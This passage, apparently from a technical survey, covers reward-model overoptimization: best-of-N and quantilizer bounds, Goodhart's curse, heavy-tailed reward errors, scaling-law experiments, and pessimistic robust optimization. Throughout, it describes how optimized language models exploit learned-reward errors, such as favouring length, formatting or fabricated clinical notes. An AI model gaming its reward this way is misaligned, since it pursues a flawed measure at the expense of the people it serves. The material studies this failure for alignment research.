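
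A small N keeps this error down, but the batch may then contain nothing as good as what π* would produce. Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ R_max·C·L/N + √N·ε_RM,

where C is the coefficient of π* and L = log(R_max/ε_RM). The bound requires N to be at least of the order of C·L. The table shows the two terms for R_max = 1, C = 4 and ε_RM = 0.01, leaving out constants and the logarithm.

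| N | Batch lacks good responses (C/N) | Reward model misjudges the choice (√N·ε_RM) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best N is on the order of (R_max·C·L/ε_RM)^(2/3), which gives a regret on the order of (R_max·C·L·ε_RM²)^(1/3). This shrinks more slowly than √C·ε_RM as the reward model improves. Ignoring the logarithm, dividing ε_RM by ten reduces the best-of-N bound by a factor of only 4.6.

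A three-response example adapted from Huang and colleagues' proofs shows how drawing too many candidates does harm. In this example, ε_RM is 0.05 and π* always gives the good response, so C = 4.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 25% | 1 | 0.93 |
| Overrated | 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 74.5% | 0 | 0 |

Best-of-N returns the overrated response whenever the batch contains it. With 20 candidates, the batch contains it 10% of the time, and the regret is about 0.05. With 100, this happens 39% of the time, and the regret is about 0.20. With 1,000, it is almost certain, and the regret is about 0.50.

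On this problem the regret can't rise any further. Huang and colleagues show that the worst-case regret grows like √N·ε_RM by constructing a different problem for each N. In the problems for larger N, the overrated response is rarer and the reward model overrates it more, until the error reaches the full range of rewards.

They also prove that no choice of N guarantees a regret much below ε_RM^(2/3) on every problem where C is small. The proof uses a ladder of responses, each a quarter as likely as the one before under π_ref but half as likely under π*. With 20 rungs, C is below 8, yet π* gives the responses beyond the top rung a million times as often as π_ref does. Best-of-N needs a large batch to find these responses, but a large batch is also more likely to include badly overrated responses.

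If the *largest* ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) is also small, best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible regret. The largest ratio is small for questions whose answers are either right or wrong, provided π_ref is right often enough. The natural choice of π* draws only from π_ref's correct answers, so the ratio is the same for all of them and the largest ratio equals C. Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, does not need the largest ratio to be small.

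The quality of the reward model made a large difference in their experiments. They drew 8,192 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. Choosing the top answer with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised it by 13.1%. On one problem they examined in detail, using answers from another model, the larger reward model scored every wrong answer below the best correct one, so a large enough batch would always yield a correct answer.

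### If only the win rate matters

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that average reward is often the wrong measure. Sriraman and Block judge a policy by its *win rate*, the probability that its response is truly better than a random one from π_ref, counting a tie as half a win. They measure the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong winner between two random responses from π_ref. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

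They object to squared error because doubling every score changes ε_RM but not which response best-of-N selects. Their conclusion differs from that of Huang and colleagues mainly because a rare response with an exceptional reward can raise the average reward a great deal but counts as only one win in the win rate.

The win rate is a suitable measure for a chatbot whose users compare answers, but less suitable for clinical notes, where an invented blood pressure and a clumsy sentence could each count as one loss. Best-of-N can still overoptimize, as measured by win rate, if N is too large.

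To prevent this, Sriraman and Block penalize a policy only for the probability it gives a response above M times what π_ref gives. The best policy under their penalty draws from π_ref but keeps only responses whose scores are in the top 1/M. In practice, one draws N responses from π_ref and returns one of the N/M highest-scoring at random. With M fixed, a larger N makes the cutoff more accurate without increasing the optimization pressure.

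### Quantilizers

This selection rule is about a decade older. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it for AI agents in general under the name *quantilizer*. The concern is that a utility function may leave out things its designers care about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market and which might cause a crash while pursuing it.

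A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what a person would typically do. It ranks the actions by estimated utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and draws at random from what remains. Each action that it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before. Let c(y) ≥ 0 be any harm that the utility function leaves out. Since no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely,

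E over the quantilizer of c(y) ≤ (1/q) · E over the base distribution of c(y).

It is enough that the base distribution causes little harm on average, so nobody has to estimate the harm of individual actions or know its maximum. The coverage coefficient of a quantilizer is 1/q, so this is the same change of measure as before. The multiplier is 1/q, not √(1/q), because the bound starts from an average rather than a root-mean-square.

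In the clinical example, a quantilizer with q = 10% writes fabricated notes 10% of the time, ten times as often as π_ref. Best-of-10 does so about as often, 9.6% of the time. With 500 candidates, a quantilizer that picks randomly from the top 50 still fabricates only about 10% of the time, while best-of-500 does so over 99% of the time. KL-regularized training has a looser cap. With learned rewards between 0 and 1, it can make a response up to e^β times as likely as under π_ref, or nearly 3,000 times at β = 8.

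*When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, restates another of Taylor's theorems. Among all policies that make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the quantilizer achieves the highest estimated utility. It does this by giving the actions with the highest estimated utility as much probability as the cap allows before moving to the next best.

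The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary behavior has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 0.1% may have a one-in-a-thousand chance. The multipliers also compound over successive choices, so an agent that quantilizes each of ten choices at q = 10% could make a harmful sequence of actions ten billion times as likely.

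*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that observes false rewards in some states. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state and then settles in a random one whose observed reward is above a threshold. Its regret over time is close to zero if only a small fraction of states are corrupt. Simple softmax policies, which favor states in proportion to the exponential of their reward, lack comparable guarantees.

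### Coverage can collapse during training

Best-of-N and quantilizers draw from a fixed distribution, but in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own responses, so it must keep producing good ones for training to reinforce them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure how rare the best responses are by 1/π(best responses), averaged over prompts. For one prompt, this is the expected number of draws needed to get a best response. It is also the coefficient C of a policy that keeps only the model's best responses, with the current model in place of π_ref.

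A model can provably start with a coverage of 6 or better and then pass through exponentially worse coverage, even as its average reward rises at every step. The proof assumes that training maximizes the true reward, so reward-model error does not cause the collapse. It also assumes a single prompt, a separate parameter for each response and exact gradients. The training method is REINFORCE, the basic gradient method that PPO builds on.

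In this setting, each step changes a response's parameter in proportion to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The parameter of a common response with a good reward can therefore grow faster than that of a rarer response with the best reward. Suppose a model gives the best response (reward 1) 17% of the time, a nearly as good one (reward 0.9) 70% of the time and a worthless one (reward 0) 13% of the time. A small gradient step raises the average reward but lowers the share of the best response. In this example, that share falls by less than a percentage point before recovering. In the problem that Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct, that share becomes exponentially small, and the training signal for the best response almost disappears.

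For a model to get within ε of the maximum reward, where ε is at most 1/64, its coverage must at some point reach exp(Θ(1/√ε)). Θ hides a constant factor. If that constant were 1, a model would have to pass through a stage where a best response appears about once in 22,000 draws to get within 0.01 of the maximum. The number of training steps grows at least in proportion to this coverage. Best-of-N on the original model would need only a few draws to find a best response.

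A KL penalty toward the original model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty must be weak for the model to get close to the maximum, and a weak penalty has little effect until coverage is very poor. Gradient training causes the collapse, not the KL-regularized objective. Its exact solution reweights the original model by exp(β r(x, y)), which is largest for the best responses, so it never makes them less likely.

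Huang, Jiang and colleagues address this by using a strong penalty and periodically resetting the reference policy to the current model. If each round of training is accurate enough, then for most prompts the model gives a best response at least half as often throughout training as it did at the start. For a class of models with fixed features, they prove that the number of training steps grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

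But with a learned reward, resets also remove the limit on how far the policy can move from the responses on which r̂ was accurate. If every round were solved exactly, t rounds at pressure β would produce the same policy as one round at tβ. In the clinical example, eight rounds at β = 1 would raise the share of fabricated notes to 97%, the same as one round at β = 8.

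## How optimization selects for errors

The coverage bounds hold for any pattern of errors, including the worst case, in which the reward model overrates exactly the responses that the optimizer favors. Random errors cause a milder version of this problem, because a response is more likely to get the top score if the reward model overrates it.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company has to choose among 100 suppliers that are all equally good, though it doesn't know this. Its estimates of their value are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. But the company picks the supplier with the highest estimate, and the largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5σ, so the winner will on average be about 2.5σ worse than its estimate.

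Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about decision analysis, in which analysts rank alternatives by estimated value, but the effect occurs whenever someone maximizes a noisy estimate.

The effect grows slowly with the number of options. Let m be the largest of n errors. For any t > 0, exp(t·m) is at most the sum of exp(t·error) over all n options, and the expected value of that sum is n·exp(t²σ²/2). Since exp(t·E[m]) is at most the expected value of exp(t·m), taking logarithms gives

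E[m] ≤ (log n)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t makes the right side σ√(2 log n). For 100 options this bound is 3.0σ, a little above the exact 2.5σ. With 10,000 options the exact figure is 3.9σ, so searching a hundred times as many options adds only 1.4σ.

The effect also shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then often the one selected. The table shows the disappointment for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, published after a reader found that the original paper had understated the disappointment. At a spacing of 1σ, the paper had given 0.22σ, less than half the correct value.

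| Spacing between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85σ | 33% |
| 1σ | 0.54σ | 73% |
| 2σ | 0.21σ | 92% |
| 3σ | 0.07σ | 98% |

The company with 100 equal suppliers lost nothing by choosing the one it did, but it did lose by believing the estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Choosing the option with the winning estimate may be the best decision available, but it is a mistake to report that estimate as the value to expect.

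A fresh estimate of the winner's value removes the bias, because the error in that estimate did not affect which option was selected. *Cross-fitting* does this with existing data by choosing the winner on one part and estimating its value on another. *Valuing Winners* (2026), an econometrics paper, finds that cross-fitting works best when the options are similar, while methods based on resampling the data often do well when the differences are moderate. With a learned reward, the fresh estimate has to come from new labels, because scoring the winning response again with the same reward model repeats the error.

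### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which uses knowledge of how much the true values vary. Suppose the true values are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ. For an option with estimate u, the probability density of its true value v is then proportional to

exp(−(v − μ)²/(2τ²) − (u − v)²/(2σ²)).

This is largest where (v − μ)/τ² = (u − v)/σ². Solving for v gives

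v = μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) · (u − μ),

which is also the average true value, because the distribution is normal. The correction moves every estimate toward the mean, keeping only the fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of its distance from it. If the true values vary as much as the errors, that fraction is one half. The highest of 100 estimates is then about 3.5σ above the mean, and the option behind it is on average 1.8σ better than the mean. If all the options are equally good, τ is zero and the correction reduces every estimate to μ.

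Selection no longer causes a bias after this correction. The formula gives the average true value of an option with estimate u, and learning that the other 99 estimates are lower doesn't change that average. The winner will on average be as good as its corrected estimate, provided that μ, τ and σ are right.

If the assumptions are wrong, some of the bias remains. A company that assumes τ = σ when the suppliers are in fact equal will halve the excess in the winner's estimate but still overestimate the winner by 1.25σ.

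When σ is the same for every option, the correction also leaves the ranking unchanged, so the company would choose the same supplier with or without it. Under these assumptions, an option with a higher estimate has a higher true value on average, so searching harder brings smaller gains than estimated but does no harm on average.

### Goodhart's curse

The choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are unbiased, but the highest one belongs to a −$20 action about 90% of the time.

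Shrinkage solves this problem if the error sizes are known. The ten true values have a mean of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. An estimate of $12 for one of the first five actions shrinks only to $11.70, while an estimate of $100 for one of the five bad actions shrinks to −$2.70. A bad action would need an estimate above $750 to rank first. But if someone believes the errors in the noisy estimates have a standard deviation of $20, the estimate of $100 shrinks only to $33 and the bad action ranks first.

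Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, uses the term *Goodhart's curse* for what this implies about AI systems. The name combines the optimizer's curse with economist Charles Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose a powerful system maximizes a function U that its designers meant to match their true values V. Even if U is an unbiased estimate of V, the search will favor options where U overestimates V, especially where the designers' method for learning V worked poorly, since the errors are largest there.

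He also argues that the Bayesian correction is insufficient when the search is wide enough. It depends on a prior and on estimates of the error sizes, and the search will favor any option for which those are wrong. This is a serious problem for ordinary reward models, which give scores without estimating their likely error.

The argument doesn't establish how much harm to expect. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. He also noted that if U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest U is still the best way to get a high V. Later work has made the conditions more precise, and the harm depends largely on how often extreme errors occur.

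### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The learned reward is r̂ = r* + Δ, where r* is the true reward and Δ is the error. Suppose a response scores 10. If r* and Δ are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each most likely contributes 5, because two values of 5 are far more probable together than a 10 and a 0. But if Δ occasionally takes extreme values, a very high score almost always comes from an extreme error on an ordinary response.

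A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. City sizes and financial returns are examples. The normal and exponential distributions are *light-tailed*.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this distinction can determine whether a KL penalty works. If r* and Δ are independent and light-tailed, and r* has no upper limit, then the optimal policy under the penalty reaches an arbitrarily high true reward as the penalty weakens.

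The reason lies in the exact solution's weights, exp(β r̂), which equal exp(β r*)·exp(β Δ). If Δ is independent of r*, the second factor has the same average at every level of r*. The true reward therefore ends up distributed exactly as if the developer had optimized r* itself at the same β. The error only uses up divergence. In the normal case, with standard deviations τ for r* and σ for Δ, a policy with KL divergence K gains

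τ² · √(2K/(τ² + σ²))

in true reward. The learned reward rises by more, and the true gain is the fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that rise, the same factor as in the Bayesian correction.

With a heavy-tailed error, the average of exp(β Δ) is infinite for every β above zero, so this argument fails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under π_ref, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average learned reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under these policies must approach its average under π_ref as the divergence goes to zero. Policies can therefore have arbitrarily high average learned reward and be essentially no better than the model before training, which they call *catastrophic Goodhart*.

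The proof constructs such a policy directly. It takes all responses that score above some high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. Each of them scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log(1/P(r̂ > t)).

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases.

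Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion draws. Raising their probability to 1% adds 15 to the average learned reward, at a divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 also adds 15, but at a divergence of only 0.0003. If the chance of a score above t is e^(−t) instead, the same method adds about 10 at a divergence of about 10, however high the threshold.

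The first of these policies has a coverage coefficient of about 100,000, so a limit on coverage would exclude it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind by replacing the KL divergence with the *Rényi divergence*, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. At order 2, the Rényi divergence equals the logarithm of C. For a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, any fixed limit on this divergence keeps the learned reward finite. This prevents runaway scores but does not guarantee that the true reward improves.

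Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. They say the outcome depends on the details of training, and they expect problems when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value. A policy can then raise its score by making rare bad responses more extreme, which adds little divergence, whereas improving ordinary responses uses up the allowed divergence.

The heaviness of the error's tail also matters for a search that keeps responses scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the responses that pass returns to that of π_ref as the threshold rises, because in the limit the search selects only for error.

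### Errors that depend on the true reward

The reassuring results for light tails assume that the error is independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues say that this seems not to hold in practice. They also show that a natural weaker assumption isn't enough. In their example, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model is then unbiased at every level of true reward, and all the tails are light. But nearly every very high score comes from a response whose true reward is between −1 and 1, so selecting for higher scores cannot raise the average true reward without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it is 1, since a true reward near 1 needs the smallest error to reach the threshold.)

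Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two cases without independence. In the first, r* and Δ are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. Among responses with a learned reward above a high threshold m, the average true reward is approximately

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) · m.

If a is larger than b, the expected true reward always rises with m. If the errors vary more than the true reward and are strongly negatively correlated with it, a + c can be negative, and then optimization makes responses steadily worse. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of learned reward lowers the expected true reward by a quarter of a point. But a + c is also the covariance between r* and r̂, so such a reward model would do worse than chance on a held-out test. When the true reward and the errors are jointly normal, a model that does better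 than chance on that test cannot fail this way.

In their second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the true reward is smallest. The true reward is never negative and averages 1. For one choice of parameters, selecting scores above ten times the minimum error reduces the average true reward to about 0.01, and stricter selection drives it to zero. When the error is independent of the true reward, heavy tails only bring the true reward back to its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the independent outcome a *weak* version of Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, and the other a *strong* version, where it is harmful.

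Optimizing a learned objective can cause harm even when its errors aren't heavy-tailed. In the clinical notes example, no error is larger than 2, but every overrated note is also bad.

### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

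They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would almost never produce it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and would gain only about 0.02 in learned reward. Best-of-N would need more than a million candidates to reach the same divergence.

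More recently, Zhang and colleagues also report that common open reward models appear approximately light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were built for, as did a half-billion-parameter model they trained themselves. They had to create heavy tails to study them, for example by raising the absolute value of each score to the eighth power and keeping its sign, which turns a score of 2 into 256 and a score of 3 into 6,561. With such rewards, training with a KL penalty became unstable, and a higher learned reward no longer reliably meant a higher score from the stronger reward model used as the judge. Stricter Rényi penalties made the relationship between the two scores more regular. The transformation does not change which response scores highest, so it would have had no effect on best-of-N.

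These measurements cannot rule out rare extreme errors, because a sample of 16,000 texts probably won't include a response that occurs once in a million draws. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and they don't show whether the errors fall on bad responses. The experiments on overoptimization suggest that the errors often do.

### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully how true reward changes as optimization continues. This would have required a huge number of human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. This *gold* model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimized a language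 model against each one, and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves fitted two formulas:

best-of-N: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

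The theory of independent normal errors predicts the term a·d, since the true reward in that theory rises in proportion to √K, but it can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are always better in the data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the errors depend on the true reward, although they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

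Larger reward models led to higher peaks in gold reward and less overoptimization. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not overoptimize faster, since its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In these experiments, a KL penalty stopped training earlier but didn't change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't apply to the other.

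The amount of preference data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them gained little. Beyond that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Four passes through the same comparisons gave no improvement over one, but a single pass through four times as many helped substantially, so the reward models were short of information rather than training steps. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons.

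The gold model's labels are correct by definition in this design, so the curves do not include any harm from annotators who misjudge what they see. Overoptimization has not gone away with better models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a persistent problem and lists response length, formatting and emojis among the features that trained models exploit.

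### How far more comparisons help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied a formula for the effect of data. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation τ, and a fraction p of all responses is suitable for any given prompt. They prove that a policy with KL divergence at most K, based on M comparisons, cannot gain more than

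τ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit is the gain from optimizing the true reward itself at that divergence. The second follows from the same argument as the bound on the optimizer's curse. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the policy can at best return the highest-reward response among those 2pM. The expected maximum of 2pM normal values grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 2pM. If 2pM is 1,000, the limit is 3.7τ, and a thousand times as much data raises it to 5.3τ.

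The bound holds even if every label is correct. Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves a gain of the same order, with or without noise in the labels.

The formula suggests that the optimization pressure K should be about log(pM), since a smaller value leaves some of the information unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. The KL divergence of best-of-N is close to log N − 1, so N can roughly double when the number of comparisons doubles.

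A test of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It measured the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached for each reward model with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. Reweighting the responses by exp(β r̂) gave similar results, as did adding noise that changed a third of the labels.

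The data do not clearly favor √log M over log M. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model, and when the labels were noisy it explained slightly more than a fit in √log M did. Both curves flatten as M grows, and they are hard to tell apart over this range. Because the fit is good from 600 comparisons upward, these reward models probably had no threshold near 2,000, unlike those of Gao and colleagues. These reward models started from much newer language models, which may need fewer examples.

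The theory treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. A real reward model generalizes from one response to another, and the single number p is a crude substitute for that generalization. The experiments also used the gold reward to choose the best N, which a developer with only a learned reward cannot do. The measured gains are therefore what the data could support if N were chosen well.

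## Robust optimization and pessimism

A developer who knows that a learned objective may be wrong can allow for the error when choosing. *Robust optimization* keeps every objective that could still be the true one. These objectives form the *uncertainty set* U, and the robust choice is the input with the best worst case:

maximize over x: the minimum over f in U of f(x).

In the newsletter example, U contains four functions, one for each group that might be the good one. A campaign that buys all ten newsletters from one group reaches only one town if the guess is wrong. Buying three newsletters from each of two groups and two from each of the other two reaches at least five towns, and no fixed campaign has a noticeably better worst case. Choosing at random which groups get three newsletters does slightly better, reaching 5.5 towns on average, whichever group is good.

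Robust optimization accounts for uncertainty about the objective but doesn't reduce it. With 100 groups of 10,000 newsletters, the robust campaign reaches 199 of a possible 10,000 towns. The impossibility theorem for optimization from samples applies to every algorithm, including robust ones.

*Distributionally robust optimization* takes the worst case over probability distributions. The objective is the average of f(x, z) over z drawn from a distribution P, and the uncertainty set contains every P that is still possible, such as all those within some KL divergence of the observed data. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits may be given images with several kinds of distortion in unknown proportions. The robust choice is the program that performs best under its worst-case mix of distortions.

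### How data determine the size of the set

An uncertainty set should contain the true objective and be no larger than the data require. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) calculates such a set for Bradley–Terry comparisons. It assumes a reward of the form θ·φ(y), with d known features and unknown weights θ.

Let θ̂ be the maximum-likelihood fit to n comparisons. For each compared pair, θ̂ and the true weights θ* each imply a gap in reward between the two responses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square difference between these implied gaps is at most about

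ρ = (C₀/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C₀ is a fixed constant. The uncertainty set contains all weights that are this close to θ̂ on the compared pairs. Four times as many comparisons halve ρ.

The number γ depends on how large reward gaps can be. The value of 1/γ is about 9.5 if the gaps cannot exceed 2, but about 400 if they can reach 6. When one response wins almost every comparison, the choices give little information about the exact size of the gap.

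The bound limits disagreement only on pairs like those people compared. If few comparisons involve a feature, the set can include very different weights for it. The set is therefore wider in some directions than in others.

### Optimizing against the worst objective

Finding the solution with the best worst case can be hard even when the uncertainty set is known. In *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017) reduce this to the easier problem of minimizing weighted averages of m known objectives. For losses between 0 and 1, they assume an optimizer that, given any weights, returns a solution whose weighted average loss is at most α times the minimum.

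Their algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats two steps:

- Run the optimizer on the current weighted average and record its solution.
- Multiply the weight of each objective by exp(η · loss), where the loss is that of the new solution on that objective and η is a small step size. Then rescale the weights to add up to one.

After T rounds it returns one of the T recorded solutions at random. If τ is the best worst-case loss that any single solution can achieve, the expected loss on every objective is at most

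ατ + √(2 log m / T).

The proof treats the weights as the moves of an adversary who tries to make the losses high. Over T rounds, this way of updating the weights is known to do almost as well as putting all the weight on whichever objective turns out worst. The average weighted loss is therefore at least the loss on the worst objective, minus the square-root term. A solution with loss at most τ on every objective also has weighted loss at most τ for any choice of weights, so the optimizer's solution never has a weighted loss above ατ. Combining these two inequalities gives the bound.

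With 100 objectives, about 920 rounds bring the square-root term down to 0.1, and with 10,000 objectives it takes only twice as many.

A version for rewards works on the newsletter example with the greedy algorithm as the optimizer, because a weighted average of monotone submodular functions is also monotone and submodular. The first round might buy seven newsletters from one group and one from each of the others. That reaches ten towns if the favored group is good and four otherwise. The next round gives more weight to the other three possibilities, so the greedy algorithm favors a different group. Once each group has been favored equally often, a campaign picked at random from these rounds reaches 5.5 towns on average, whichever group is good.

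The random choice is a limitation for someone who runs only one campaign, since that campaign may reach only four towns. But Chen and colleagues prove that finding a single solution with a comparable guarantee is NP-hard in general, even when every objective is linear. However, if the losses and the set of solutions are convex, the average of the T solutions is as good as a random one. In their digit-reading experiment, averaging the predictions of 50 networks gave a worst-case loss of 0.34 on one set of distortions, compared with 1.31 for picking one of the 50 at random.

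The algorithm needs a list of candidate objectives that it can evaluate anywhere. In the digit experiment, the researchers chose the four distortions themselves and could apply them to any image. Someone with only samples of an unknown reward must build this list from the data, usually by assuming a form for the reward. Chen and colleagues extend their method to infinite families of objectives whose parameters lie in a convex set, which would cover the linear rewards of Zhu and colleagues. The method then protects against every reward in the family, but its protection is limited to that family.

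### Choosing by a lower bound

For linear rewards no adversary is necessary, because the worst case has a formula. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so fix some reference response y₀ and let x = φ(y) − φ(y₀). The lowest reward of y relative to y₀ that the uncertainty set allows is

θ̂·x − ρ·√(x·Σ⁻¹x),

where Σ is the average of the matrices zzᵀ over the compared pairs, and z is the difference between the two responses' features. (Zhu and colleagues add a small term to Σ in case it has no inverse.) The penalty after the minus sign is large when y differs from y₀ in ways that few comparisons tested. Choosing the response or policy with the highest lower bound is called *pessimism*, and Zhu and colleagues call this version *pessimistic maximum likelihood*. They suggest using the most common response in the data as the reference.

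The paper gives an example with four responses in which pessimism works and maximizing the fitted reward doesn't. The example is abstract, but its numbers could describe clinical notes. Suppose an invented vital sign lowers a note's reward by 1 and a tidy layout raises it by 0.1. Each feature can be present or absent, so there are four possible notes, and the best is tidy with no invented vital sign.

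In n − 1 of the n comparisons, both notes contain an invented vital sign and only one is tidy. These comparisons measure the value of a tidy layout very accurately. The remaining comparison is between an untidy note with an invented vital sign and a plain note without one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator prefers the note with the invented vital sign with probability σ(−1), or about 27%.

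When that happens, the only evidence about invention favors it, so maximum likelihood gives invention the largest weight the model allows, which is about 1.36 under Zhu and colleagues' limits on θ. The table shows the result for n = 10,000 with an accurate layout estimate, the plain note as the reference, and ρ = 4/√n.

| Note | True reward | Fitted reward | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
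| Tidy, invented vital sign | −0.9 | 1.46 | 4.00 | −2.54 |
| Untidy, invented vital sign | −1.0 | 1.36 | 4.00 | −2.64 |
| Untidy, nothing invented | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy, nothing invented | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Maximizing the fitted reward selects the tidy note with the invented vital sign, at a regret of 1. Zhu and colleagues state that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. More data do not help because all the additional comparisons are about layout. (Their written proof covers only n above 500, but the claim is also true for smaller n. If the annotator prefers the invented vital sign, the fitted weight on invention can fail to be positive only if the tidy note wins more than 80% of the other comparisons, which is unlikely. The expected regret is above 0.25 for every n.)

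The penalty on invention doesn't shrink as n grows, because the radius ρ falls like 1/√n but only 1/n of the comparisons test invention, which multiplies the penalty by √n. The penalty on layout shrinks, so the lower bound is eventually highest for the best note, and the regret falls at least as fast as 1/√n.

### Which policies the data must cover

Pessimism succeeds here although the data hardly cover notes with invented vital signs. Write low(π) for the lower bound on the true reward of policy π, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest lower bound. If the uncertainty set contains the true reward, then

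regret = r*(π*) − r*(π̂) ≤ r*(π*) − low(π̂) ≤ r*(π*) − low(π*).

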